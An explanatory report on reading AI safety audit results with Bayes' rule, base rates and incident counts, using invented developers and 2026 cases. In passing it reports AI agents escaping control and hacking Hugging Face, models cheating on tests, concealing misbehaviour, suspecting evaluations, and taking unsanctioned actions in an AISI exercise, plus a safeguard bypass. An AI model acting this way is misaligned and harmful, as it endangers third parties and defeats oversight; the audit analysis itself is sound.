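# Comparing safety audit results across AI developers with different failure records

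## Safety audits of AI developers and the terms needed to read them

In a safety audit of an AI developer, people outside the company examine whether its models and practices are as safe as the company claims or as some standard requires. Outside audits are routine in finance, aviation and food, but they are new in AI, and the vocabulary has not settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms that a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. It uses "assessment" for either or both, and defines an audit as an assessment in which a qualified party works systematically through the evidence to give other people assurance. For the most capable models, it says the auditor should have deep access to information the company does not publish.

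Companies use "evaluation" and "assessment" differently, so a "third-party evaluation" in a company's announcement may mean a single test or months of work on site. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation as a particular test or measurement, and an assessment as a broader judgement that draws on tests, documents and interviews. People often call all of this auditing, which does no harm as long as the reader finds out what the auditors did.

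### What auditors examine, and who they are

Most audits start with the model's behaviour. Testers give the model questions or tasks and study its responses to learn what it can do, such as hack into a server, or what it tends to do without being asked, such as lie. OpenAI describes one test for deliberate underperformance, in which Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test.

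Auditors also attack a model's safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and blocks meant to stop misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a single attack pattern that got past them across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied.

Audits pay much less attention to the organisation itself. An auditor examining it would ask who has the power to stop a release, how the company protects its models from theft, and what it does with models that only its own staff use. Brundage and colleagues think auditing the organisation is essential, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. In their survey of practice up to December 2025, they found that outside assessors concentrated on the technical systems, often on the model alone.

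Safety auditors come from non-profit research groups such as METR and Transluce, government institutes in Britain and the United States, and, more recently, consulting firms. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic as evaluators. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other firms under a separate business relationship. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), neither company addressed this possible conflict of interest in its press release.

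Developers also test their own models, usually far more than any outsider does, and their staff know the systems better, but they lack independence. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so a launch can go ahead. Outsiders face less of that pressure but have fewer resources, including time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release but got four, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such work, states that independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more.

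Outside assessments also differ in purpose. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, outsiders check or repeat the developer's tests. In robustness work, they test the same safety claim with methods they choose themselves. In supplementation, they lend the developer expertise or extra staff, which is closer to contract work than to a check. Readers comparing results need to know which purpose each assessment served. A clean confirmatory review is good evidence that the company ran its tests properly, but weaker evidence that the defect is absent, because the review can miss whatever the original tests missed.

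### Arrangements and duties in late 2026

Almost all safety audits of AI developers are voluntary. NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law yet required outside evaluations, and that the European Union's AI Act recommends but does not require them for large developers. Illinois will be an exception when its audit requirement takes effect in 2028.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's law firm summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), notes that the document is one page long. The accord commits the companies to four layers of control: technical controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Kumari's *US AI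 accord* notes that it does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Two signatories can therefore both meet their commitments with audits that have very little in common.

OpenAI moved next. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, the company named four outside assessors who would work for a time inside its own environment:

- Apollo Research will place six people there for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them aligned or under control.
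- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports, which makes its part look like supplementation.

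OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics immediately said that the embedded assessment projects did not provide it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its own terms fall short of that access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI responded in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The blogger thezvi observed on 28 November, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That seems the most serious gap,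 because it again leaves the organisation's practices outside the audit.

The publication terms matter just as much, because a public report can omit defects that the auditors found. Transluce is not allowed to publish findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the full version.

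Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for differences of this kind, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not the developer.

| Level | What it offers | Status, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company; speaks mainly to the properties of a particular system | The peak of existing practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
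| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader look at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, and a wider range of systems and processes examined | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

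METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. The November pilots at OpenAI are probably closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2 because, although some of the access is unusually deep, nobody surveys the company as a whole. Passes at AAL-1 and AAL-2 are different evidence, even when the two reports use the same words.

### What counts as a failure

Comparing failure rates requires agreement on what is failing. It could be a single test run, in which a model attempts a task once and does something it should not. It could be a release, which is a particular version of a model that the developer puts into use. It could also be a company practice, such as letting experimental agents (models that act on their own over many steps) run with a live internet connection.

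A developer's failure rate depends heavily on whether the auditor counts test runs or releases. Suppose a developer puts each of ten releases through 10,000 test runs and sees 50 bad runs in total. The failure rate per run is one in 2,000. If all 50 bad runs came from the same release, the failure rate per release is one in ten. If every release produced five, and the auditor fails any release with a bad run, all ten releases fail. Auditors who set different rules for failing a release can report different failure rates for identical behaviour.

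Practices are even harder to count, because one careless habit can spoil several releases in a row, making a single cause look like four separate failures, and can also do damage when no release is involved. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the wrong conclusion people reach when they judge the whole by examining only one part, such as a model in isolation.

An ongoing lawsuit shows how easily incidents can be confused with bad releases. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, whose agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that July. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Even if a court accepts all 80, the figure is not a count of bad releases, and nobody can turn it into a rate without knowing how many releases, runs or hours of agent activity it covers.

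The release is the most convenient unit for most purposes, because customers buy releases and regulators might hold them back. A release is failing if it has the serious defect the audit looks for, and sound if it does not. "Sound" refers only to that defect, so a release that is sound with respect to hacking can still give dangerous medical advice.

### The terms, in counts of 1,000 releases

An audit of a release ends in either a flag, meaning the auditors reported the defect, or a pass, meaning they did not. Given the publication terms above, a pass does not establish that the release has no such defect.

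Audits make mistakes in both directions. Picture 1,000 failing releases and 1,000 sound ones, all of which go through the same audit, with these results:

| | Flag | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 failing releases | 700 | 300 |
| 1,000 sound releases | 100 | 900 |

The detection rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of failing releases that the audit flags, here 700 in 1,000, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound releases that the audit flags, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Specificity is the share of sound releases that the audit does not flag, here 90%.

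The likelihood ratio combines the two rows. It is the probability of a result from a failing release divided by the probability of the same result from a sound one. For a flag, that is 700 divided by 100, or 7. For a pass, it is 300 divided by 900, or one third, so a sound release is three times as likely to pass as a failing one. A ratio of 1 would mean that the result gave no information about whether the release was sound.

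The 300 in the table counts passes among failing releases. Neither it nor the other figures give the chance that a release that has just passed is a failing one. To calculate that chance, a reader also needs the prior failure rate, which is the probability before the audit that the release is a failing one. If 50 out of 1,000 comparable releases are failing, the prior failure rate is 5%. The updated probability (the posterior, in textbooks) is the probability that the release is a failing one given the audit result. If 1,000 comparable releases had all passed and 20 of them were failing, the updated probability after a pass would be 2%.

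Analysts usually take the prior failure rate from the developer's record, meaning what people know of its past failures before the present audit. How informative a record is depends on the developer's exposure, the amount of activity in which failures could have occurred. Analysts can measure exposure in releases, test runs or agent-hours (one agent working for one hour). Two failures in 1,000 agent-hours is a rate 100 times as high as two failures in 100,000. When a developer has too little exposure for a reliable estimate, an analyst can estimate its rate partly from the rates of other developers. This is called pooling. Statisticians also call it shrinkage because it pulls extreme estimates towards the common average.

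### Three invented developers

Real records are messy and disputed, so an invented example is easier to reason with. Developers A, B and C and their numbers are all fictional.

| Developer | Past releases | Failing releases | Failing, per 1,000 at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 | 50 |
| B | 10 | 3 | 300 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 |

We assume for now that the counts are complete, meaning that we know whether each past release failed. Even so, the figures in the last column are not equally reliable. A's figure is based on 40 releases, B's on ten, and C's zero on only three, which is too few to be confident that C will never produce a failing release.

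Each of the three companies now submits a new release to the same standard audit, which flags 70% of failing releases and 10% of sound ones, as shown in the table above. Assume too that the audit works equally well at all three companies, though real auditors could not take this for granted because they have different access at each. The auditors report no defect in any of the releases. Are the three releases equally safe?

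## How a prior failure rate changes what an audit result means

The three releases differ in safety, although all three passed. If 1,000 releases from a developer with A's failure rate of 5% went through the standard audit, 50 would be defective, and 15 of those would pass, along with 855 of the 950 sound ones. Of the 870 releases that passed, 1.7% would be defective. At B's rate of 30%, 90 of the 300 defective releases would pass, along with 630 of the 700 sound ones, so 12.5% of the 720 that passed would be defective. B's release is therefore about seven times as likely as A's to have the defect.

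| Per 1,000 releases | A (5% failing) | B (30% failing) |
|---|---|---|
| Failing releases that pass | 15 | 90 |
| Sound releases that pass | 855 | 630 |
| Failing releases that the audit flags | 35 | 210 |
| Sound releases that the audit flags | 95 | 70 |
| Updated probability after a pass | 1.7% | 12.5% |
| Updated probability after a flag | 27% | 75% |

The predictive value of a flag is the share of flagged releases that are failing, which is 27% for A and 75% for B. Medical statisticians call the equivalent figure for a test its positive predictive value. The predictive value of a pass is the share of passing releases that are sound, which is 98.3% for A and 87.5% for B. Both values depend on the developer's prior failure rate as well as on the audit, so the same audit produces different values for A and B.

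The 5% and 30% are the raw rates from the two records. Better estimates exist, but these will do for the arithmetic.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, written in odds, gives the same answers as counting out 1,000 releases, but it is shorter and separates the record's contribution from the audit's. Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false, so a 5% probability of failing is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

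The rule comes from counting the same releases in two ways. Take the share of all releases that are failing and also pass. It equals the share that are failing, multiplied by the share of failing ones that pass. It also equals the share that pass, multiplied by the share of passing ones that are failing. With P for probability and a vertical bar for "given", that is

P(failing | pass) × P(pass) = P(failing) × P(pass | failing)

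and the same reasoning for sound releases gives

P(sound | pass) × P(pass) = P(sound) × P(pass | sound)

Divide the upper line by the lower one. P(pass) cancels, and what remains is

P(failing | pass) / P(sound | pass) = [P(failing) / P(sound)] × [P(pass | failing) / P(pass | sound)]

The updated odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. This also holds when an audit raises a flag. *Bayesian Statistics in Software Engineering* (Furia, 2016) gives the rule for any two competing hypotheses and calls the likelihood ratio by its other common name, the Bayes factor.

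In the standard audit, a pass multiplies the odds by 1/3 and a flag multiplies them by 7. A's odds start at 1 to 19 (5%) and move to 1 to 57 (1.7%) after a pass or 7 to 19 (27%) after a flag. B's odds start at 3 to 7 (30%) and move to 1 to 7 (12.5%) after a pass or 3 to 1 (75%) after a flag.

A's release is still slightly less likely to be failing after a flag (27%) than B's is before any audit (30%), because B's prior odds of failure are about eight times A's and a flag multiplies the odds by only seven. On these numbers, someone who blocks A's flagged release but allows B's unaudited one is allowing the riskier release.

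Bayes' rule gives a useless result for C if an analyst uses C's raw failure rate of zero as the prior. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero, so the estimated probability of failure for C's release would stay at 0% however many flags the audit raised. C's record is too short to justify that certainty, so the analyst needs a prior above zero.

### How many passes make up for a bad record

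Furia explains that Bayes' rule can be applied repeatedly, with the posterior from one result becoming the prior for the next. If B's release passes several independent audits, each as good as the standard one, each pass cuts the odds that the release is unsafe to a third of their previous value.

| Passes in a row | Failing releases left, per 1,000 | Sound releases left, per 1,000 | Updated probability for B |
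|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| 1 | 90 | 630 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 27 | 567 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 510 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 459 | 0.5% |

B needs two passes to get below 5%, A's level before any audit, and three to get below 1.7%, A's level after one pass. For any other target, the number of passes needed is the logarithm of (prior odds ÷ target odds) divided by the logarithm of 3, rounded up. To get below 1%, for example, A needs two passes and B needs four.

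Better audits shorten the process considerably. If the detection rate were 90% instead of 70%, with the same false-alarm rate, the ratio for a pass would be 10/90, or 1/9, so one pass would count as much as two from the standard audit.

Independence means that a failing release that passed one audit is no more likely than any other failing release to pass the next. Two teams that run the same test will both miss the failures it can't detect. In the extreme case, the second team always gets the same result as the first, so its pass adds no information and B stays at 12.5%.

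The calculation has to include flags as well as passes. A flag and a pass together multiply the odds by 7/3, in either order, which leaves A at 11% and B at 50%. It takes two passes to outweigh one flag. Suppose B commissions three audits of its release, gets two passes and a flag, and publishes only the passes. A reader who applies the rule correctly to the published results gets 4.5%, instead of the 25% that all three results would give.

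### Strength of evidence and probability of failure

People who read an audit report usually want to know how likely the release is to fail, but an audit's results mostly measure how strongly the evidence favours a sound release over a failing one. A pass is equally strong evidence for A and B, because it divides the odds of failure by three in both cases. Their probabilities of failure after a pass are still very different.

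A pass is equally strong evidence at both developers. It lowers B's probability by 17.5 percentage points and A's by only 3.3 because A's started lower, and this difference can make the audit look far more informative at B.

Furia reproduces a scale by the statistician Harold Jeffreys that grades evidence by its ratio alone, with no prior. A ratio of up to 3 is "barely worth mentioning", and "strong" evidence starts above 10. A pass from the standard audit favours a sound release by 3 to 1, which puts it at the top of the weakest band. A flag has a ratio of 7, which is below the threshold for "strong". The labels are only conventions, but they are a useful reminder that a clean audit is limited evidence of a sound release.

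Even strong evidence can leave a high probability of failure. In Furia's own example, a program checks other programs for overflow, an error in which a number becomes too large for the space set aside for it. The checker is right 99% of the time on clean and faulty programs alike, so a clean program is 99 times as likely to pass as a faulty one. That makes a pass far stronger evidence than the standard audit can provide. But only 1% of the programs are clean, so a program that passes still has a 50% chance of being faulty.

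Medical testing shows the same effect for positive results. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) cites an example that Germany's public health institute published for rapid coronavirus tests. The test detects 80% of infections and wrongly reports infection in 2% of healthy people. When 5 people in 10,000 are infected, a positive result is correct 2% of the time. When 1,000 in 10,000 are infected, it is correct 81.6% of the time. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean* explains that prevalence is a property of the population that takes the test, not of the test. A developer's prior failure rate is likewise not a property of the audit, so an auditor who describes only the audit leaves out information the reader needs to interpret the result.

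### Ignoring the record, or ignoring the audit

One way readers can misinterpret an audit result is by ignoring the prior failure rate, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. They often do this by confusing a conditional probability with its inverse. If an audit passes 90% of sound releases, a reader may wrongly conclude that a release that passed is 90% likely to be sound. If it flags 70% of failing releases, a reader may make the same mistake and conclude that a flagged release is 70% likely to be failing.

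With the standard audit, these readings are correct only for a developer with a prior failure rate of 25%. At that rate, the share of releases that the audit flags equals the share that are failing, so the probability that a failing release is flagged equals the probability that a flagged release is failing. Among 1,000 releases from such a developer, 250 are failing, and the audit flags 175 of them plus 75 sound ones, for a total of 250 flags. A reader who claims to judge every developer "on the audit alone" is therefore in effect giving all of them a prior failure rate of 25%, which is five times A's rate and somewhat below B's.

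The opposite error is to trust the record so much that the audit changes nothing. It would be a mistake for A's managers to dismiss a flag because most flags against releases like theirs, 95 out of 130, are false alarms. A flagged release from A is about 16 times as likely to be failing as one that passed, and a 27% chance of a serious defect is substantial. The same error can count against B if a customer who remembers its three bad releases still puts the new one's risk at 30% after it has passed two independent audits. By then the estimate should be 4.5%.

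A subtler mistake is to multiply the prior failure rate by the detection rate and treat the result as the probability that a flagged release is failing. For A, this gives 5% × 70% = 3.5%, which would mean that a flag makes failure less likely than the 5% estimated before the audit. The 3.5% is the share of all A's releases that are both failing and flagged. Dividing it by 13%, the share of A's releases that the audit flags, gives the probability that a flagged release is failing.

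### Experiments on base-rate neglect

In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys put the best-known test of such reasoning to a medically trained group at Harvard. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. If nothing is known about a person's symptoms, what is the chance that a positive result means they have the disease? Of 1,000 people, one is ill and about 50 healthy people test positive, so the answer is roughly 1 in 51, or 2%. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that 18% of the group gave that answer and 45% said 95%.

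Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues found similar proportions 36 years later, when they asked 61 physicians, other hospital staff and medical students the same question (*Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, 2014). Fourteen answered 2%, and 27 answered 95%. Seniority made little difference. *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* (Science News) reports that six of 25 attending physicians and two of ten students answered correctly. The study was small and covered only one hospital.

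It is less clear how much the question's wording caused the wrong answers. The Harvard question omits the test's detection rate, so the 2% answer assumes that the test always detects the disease. Cosmides and Tooby rewrote the question using whole numbers of people, and 72% of their participants answered correctly. But they also added the detection rate, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the whole numbers.

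Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, made a cleaner comparison between percentages and natural frequencies, which are counts from one population, such as "8 out of 10 women with cancer" and "95 out of 990 without". They gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems, each in two of four versions. Some versions used percentages and the others used natural frequencies. An answer counted only if the number was correct and the student's written working showed a valid method. By this standard, students solved 16% or 28% of problems with percentages, depending on how the problem was laid out, and 46% or 50% with natural frequencies.

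Later work found a smaller effect. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which an average of 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities. The format helps a great deal in relative terms, but about three quarters of people still fail. Weber and colleagues found that many participants converted the counts back into percentages and then struggled to solve the problem. They attribute this partly to years of school exercises in probabilities.

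Training people to interpret statistics may help more than changing how the statistics are presented. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study of 160 gynaecologists, 21% of whom could work out what a positive mammogram meant from the usual percentages. After they learned to translate percentages into natural frequencies, 87% could.

People also make errors other than base-rate neglect. In the Salzburg data, the most common invalid method, at 14% of all answers, was the multiplication error described above, which uses the base rate but leaves out the false alarms. Only 1% of answers gave the base rate alone, which ignores the test result entirely. Yet Gigerenzer and Hoffrage recall experiments from the 1960s in which Ward Edwards and his colleagues found people "conservative", meaning that they revised their estimates in the right direction but not far enough.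 Johnson and Tubau conclude that the typical error depends on how the question is presented, and that "base-rate neglect" is too simple as a general explanation.

People can be confident in their answers and still be wrong. Hefter and colleagues gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight medical problems with figures in percentages. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of answers were wrong, and when the researchers weighted answers by stated confidence, confident errors outweighed confident correct answers. The physicians did not do significantly better than the students. Specialists and senior physicians did better than junior ones, but the groups had only 19 and 11 people, so that finding needs to be replicated.

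All these experiments concern medical tests and similar puzzles, mostly with positive results, whereas readers of AI audits will more often see a pass. They would probably still make the same errors. A simple remedy is to print the expected counts for 1,000 releases from a comparable developer, divided into failing and sound releases at that developer's rate. Johnson and Tubau note that counts help little unless they show how the groups nest inside one population. A table of 1,000 failing and 1,000 sound releases gives the detection rate correctly, but 300 of the 1,200 releases in its pass column are failing, or 25%, and that figure is right only for a developer half of whose releases fail.

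### When the prior is in dispute

A developer that compares badly can reasonably object that the prior failure rate is somebody's opinion. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, clinicians overestimated the probability of disease both before and after testing, so professional experience does not guarantee a sensible prior. But a reader who leaves the prior out has still chosen one without noticing. It is better to try several priors and see how much the conclusion changes, as Furia recommends.

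| Prior failure rate | After a pass | After a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 7% |
| 2% | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 27% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 44% |
| 15% | 5.6% | 55% |
| 30% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 50% | 25% | 87.5% |

Suppose analysts' estimates of the prior failure rates range from 2% to 10% for A and from 15% to 50% for B. After a pass, the range is 0.7% to 3.6% for A and 5.6% to 25% for B. These ranges do not overlap, so A's release is safer whichever analyst is right, although the estimates for A still differ by a factor of about five. The disagreement about A matters more after a flag, because its range is then 12.5% to 44%, and the two ends might well call for different decisions.

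The odds form shows why one result cannot settle such a dispute. If two analysts start with odds that differ by a factor of five and multiply them by the same likelihood ratio, their final odds still differ by a factor of five, however strong the evidence. But strong evidence pushes both analysts' probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the difference stops mattering for the decision. Statisticians then say that the data "swamps" the prior.

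An audit has to be very good before a pass can settle the question regardless of the developer's prior failure rate. If an audit has a detection rate of 99% and the same 10% false-alarm rate as the standard audit, the likelihood ratio for a pass is 1/90. A pass then lowers prior failure rates of 5%, 30% and 50% to 0.06%, 0.5% and 1.1%, so someone who accepts anything below 2% would reach the same decision from all three. A pass on the standard audit lowers them to 1.7%, 12.5% and 25%. Only the first is below 2%, so the decision still depends on the prior.

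A flag can become decisive more easily than a clean result, because other people can often check it. If an audit still detects only 70% of failing releases but raises a false alarm on just one sound release in 1,000, its flags have a ratio of 700, which takes A to 97% and B to 99.7%. Even a developer with a prior failure rate of 1% ends up at 88%. The attack that the UK's AI Security Institute found on GPT-5.5's safeguards is close to this kind of evidence, since engineers can run it again and see whether it works. If they can reproduce the defect, they don't need OpenAI's past record to interpret it. Auditors can't demonstrate the absence of a defect in a comparable way, so a developer's record matters most when they have found nothing.

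The choice of prior failure rate matters most for C. Three sound releases in a row would be unremarkable at A's failure rate and would still happen about a third of the time at B's. The chance that C's new release is unsound despite passing the standard audit could therefore reasonably be 1.7%, using A's rate, or 12.5%, using B's, and a single pass does little to show which rate applies.

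## Estimating a developer's failure rate from its incident record

The rates of 5% for A and 30% for B assume that both companies noticed every failing release and made it public. If A notices only half of its failing releases, it has had about four rather than the two on its record, and its prior failure rate is 10%. A new release that passed the standard audit would then have a 3.6% chance of being a failing release, about twice the earlier figure. If A notices only one in six, its rate is 30%, the same as B's.

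Analysts seldom get a list of failing releases in any case. Developers mostly publish incidents, single events in which a model or an agent did something it should not have done. Four quantities determine how many incidents reach the public:

reported incidents = true rate × exposure × share detected × share disclosed

The true rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. The share detected is the fraction of incidents that somebody notices, and the share disclosed is the fraction of noticed incidents that the developer publishes. To estimate the true rate, an analyst divides the number of reported incidents by the product of the exposure, the share detected and the share disclosed.

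Two more invented developers, D and E, show how much the correction can matter.

| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 40 | 6 |
| Exposure, in agent-hours | 10 million | 2 million |
| Share detected | 80% | 30% |
| Share disclosed | 100% | 50% |
| Reported incidents per million agent-hours | 4 | 3 |
| Estimated incidents that took place | 50 | 40 |
| Estimated true rate per million agent-hours | 5 | 20 |

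D has nearly seven times as many recorded incidents as E. Dividing by exposure brings their rates close together, with D's still slightly higher. After correction for detection and disclosure, E's rate is four times D's.

The detection shares are estimates, so it helps to try other values. If E detects between 20% and 60% of its incidents, its true rate is between 10 and 30 per million, which is still above D's. D's rate would reach 20 per million only if D missed four out of five incidents. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

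By the same arithmetic, a developer's incident count can jump when its systems are no worse. If E improved its monitoring to D's standard and published every incident it detected, it would report 32 in its next 2 million agent-hours instead of 6, with its true rate unchanged.

### Where the four terms come from

Exposure should be in the company's own logs. An investigator with access to internal records can compare them with what the company published to find the share of detected incidents that it disclosed. The share of all incidents that were detected is much harder to estimate, because nobody can count the undetected ones.

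One way to estimate the share of incidents a developer detects is to have two teams search the same activity separately. Suppose outside reviewers search developer D's logs without seeing D's own list of incidents, and find 20, of which D already knew about 16. D's estimated detection rate is then 80%. This method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to estimate fish populations. The estimate is too high if both teams find the blatant incidents and miss the subtle ones, which seems likely with AI agents.

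A recent agreement might make such a comparison possible at a real company. Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from outside the period of its known incidents, so METR could find cases that Anthropic missed.

Some reported incidents may also be false alarms, which the relation doesn't account for. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that the company's monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. An analyst should count only flags that someone has reviewed.

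To get a prior failure rate for releases from an incident rate, the analyst first has to sort the incidents by release. The resulting list of failing releases can be more complete than the list of incidents, except for releases whose defect seldom shows, because one noticed incident is enough to identify a failing release. If E notices each incident with a probability of 30%, independently of the others, it has an 83% chance of noticing at least one of five incidents from the same release.

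### OpenAI's 27 incidents and its 80

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best-known dispute over what share of its incidents a developer has disclosed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to having lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing" and that it refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents by then. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) gives 28.

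No court has tested these allegations. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told reporters the suit appeared to single the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Neither outlet quotes him confirming or disputing the figure of 80.

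If the state is right, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of the incidents it knew of. This estimate also assumes that both counts use the same definition and that the 80 include all the published cases. The definition is loose, and IBTimes UK cautions that the number does not mean 80 successful attacks.

The share detected is much harder to estimate from these figures. OpenAI's monitoring missed the most serious case. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company in August that it did not know its agent had escaped until Hugging Face had found the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. If OpenAI notices 80% of such events, the 80 it noticed imply a total of about 100, and if it notices 40%, they imply about 200. Neither total can be converted to a rate, because the exposure is unknown.

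OpenAI has told readers not to infer a failure rate from its publications. On 16 September 2026, it published six reports and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will disclose misalignment in future. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models". OpenAI also admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal.

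Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams decide what happens next. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will take up to six business days to publish cases that are ready for disclosure and up to 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, will take longer. The worst incidents will therefore tend to be published last. The Hugging Face attack, for example, would have been on this slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

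Even the six reports are hard to count consistently. One covers 27 summaries that a model had altered (unrelated to the 27 incidents in California's complaint). Another covers two occasions, in October and January. Anyone adding up a developer's incidents has to choose whether to count reports, occasions or altered files, and then use the same unit for every other developer.

If the framework works, OpenAI's published count will rise for a while, simply because OpenAI will be disclosing a larger share of its incidents. A high count can even be mildly good news. In its June review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed such behaviour and shared its internal incidents. A falling count can also be bad news. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* quotes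 METR's warning that it could be more worried if visible misbehaviour fell sharply, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

### AISI's 122 runs

The OpenAI case lacked a figure for exposure. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own, and it published both the count and the exposure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

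With only those numbers, a reader could tell that about 8% of runs went wrong and which two models were responsible, but not which model was more prone to failure. Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten bad runs. If AISI had run it 99 times and Sol 11 times, both would have failed in one run in 11, and Mythos 5 would have had more bad runs only because it was run more often.

AISI does give the runs for these two models, and they were not so lopsided.

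| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

So Mythos 5 also did worse per run, by a factor of about seven, but that factor is less reliable than it seems. AISI stresses that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained effort by a single agent. Later agents also found and used what an earlier one had left behind, so the runs influenced each other. In the extreme case, if all nine bad Mythos 5 runs stemmed from a single run, the comparison would be one independent start in 43 runs against one in 35, which is almost no difference. The true difference is probably somewhere between these two estimates, and the numbers would be small even if every run were independent.

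The test conditions matter too. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. A fair comparison would need the number of those faulty runs for each model. AISI says it cannot tell how likely the behaviour is under other conditions, so the 21% should not go into an estimate for Mythos 5 in ordinary use.

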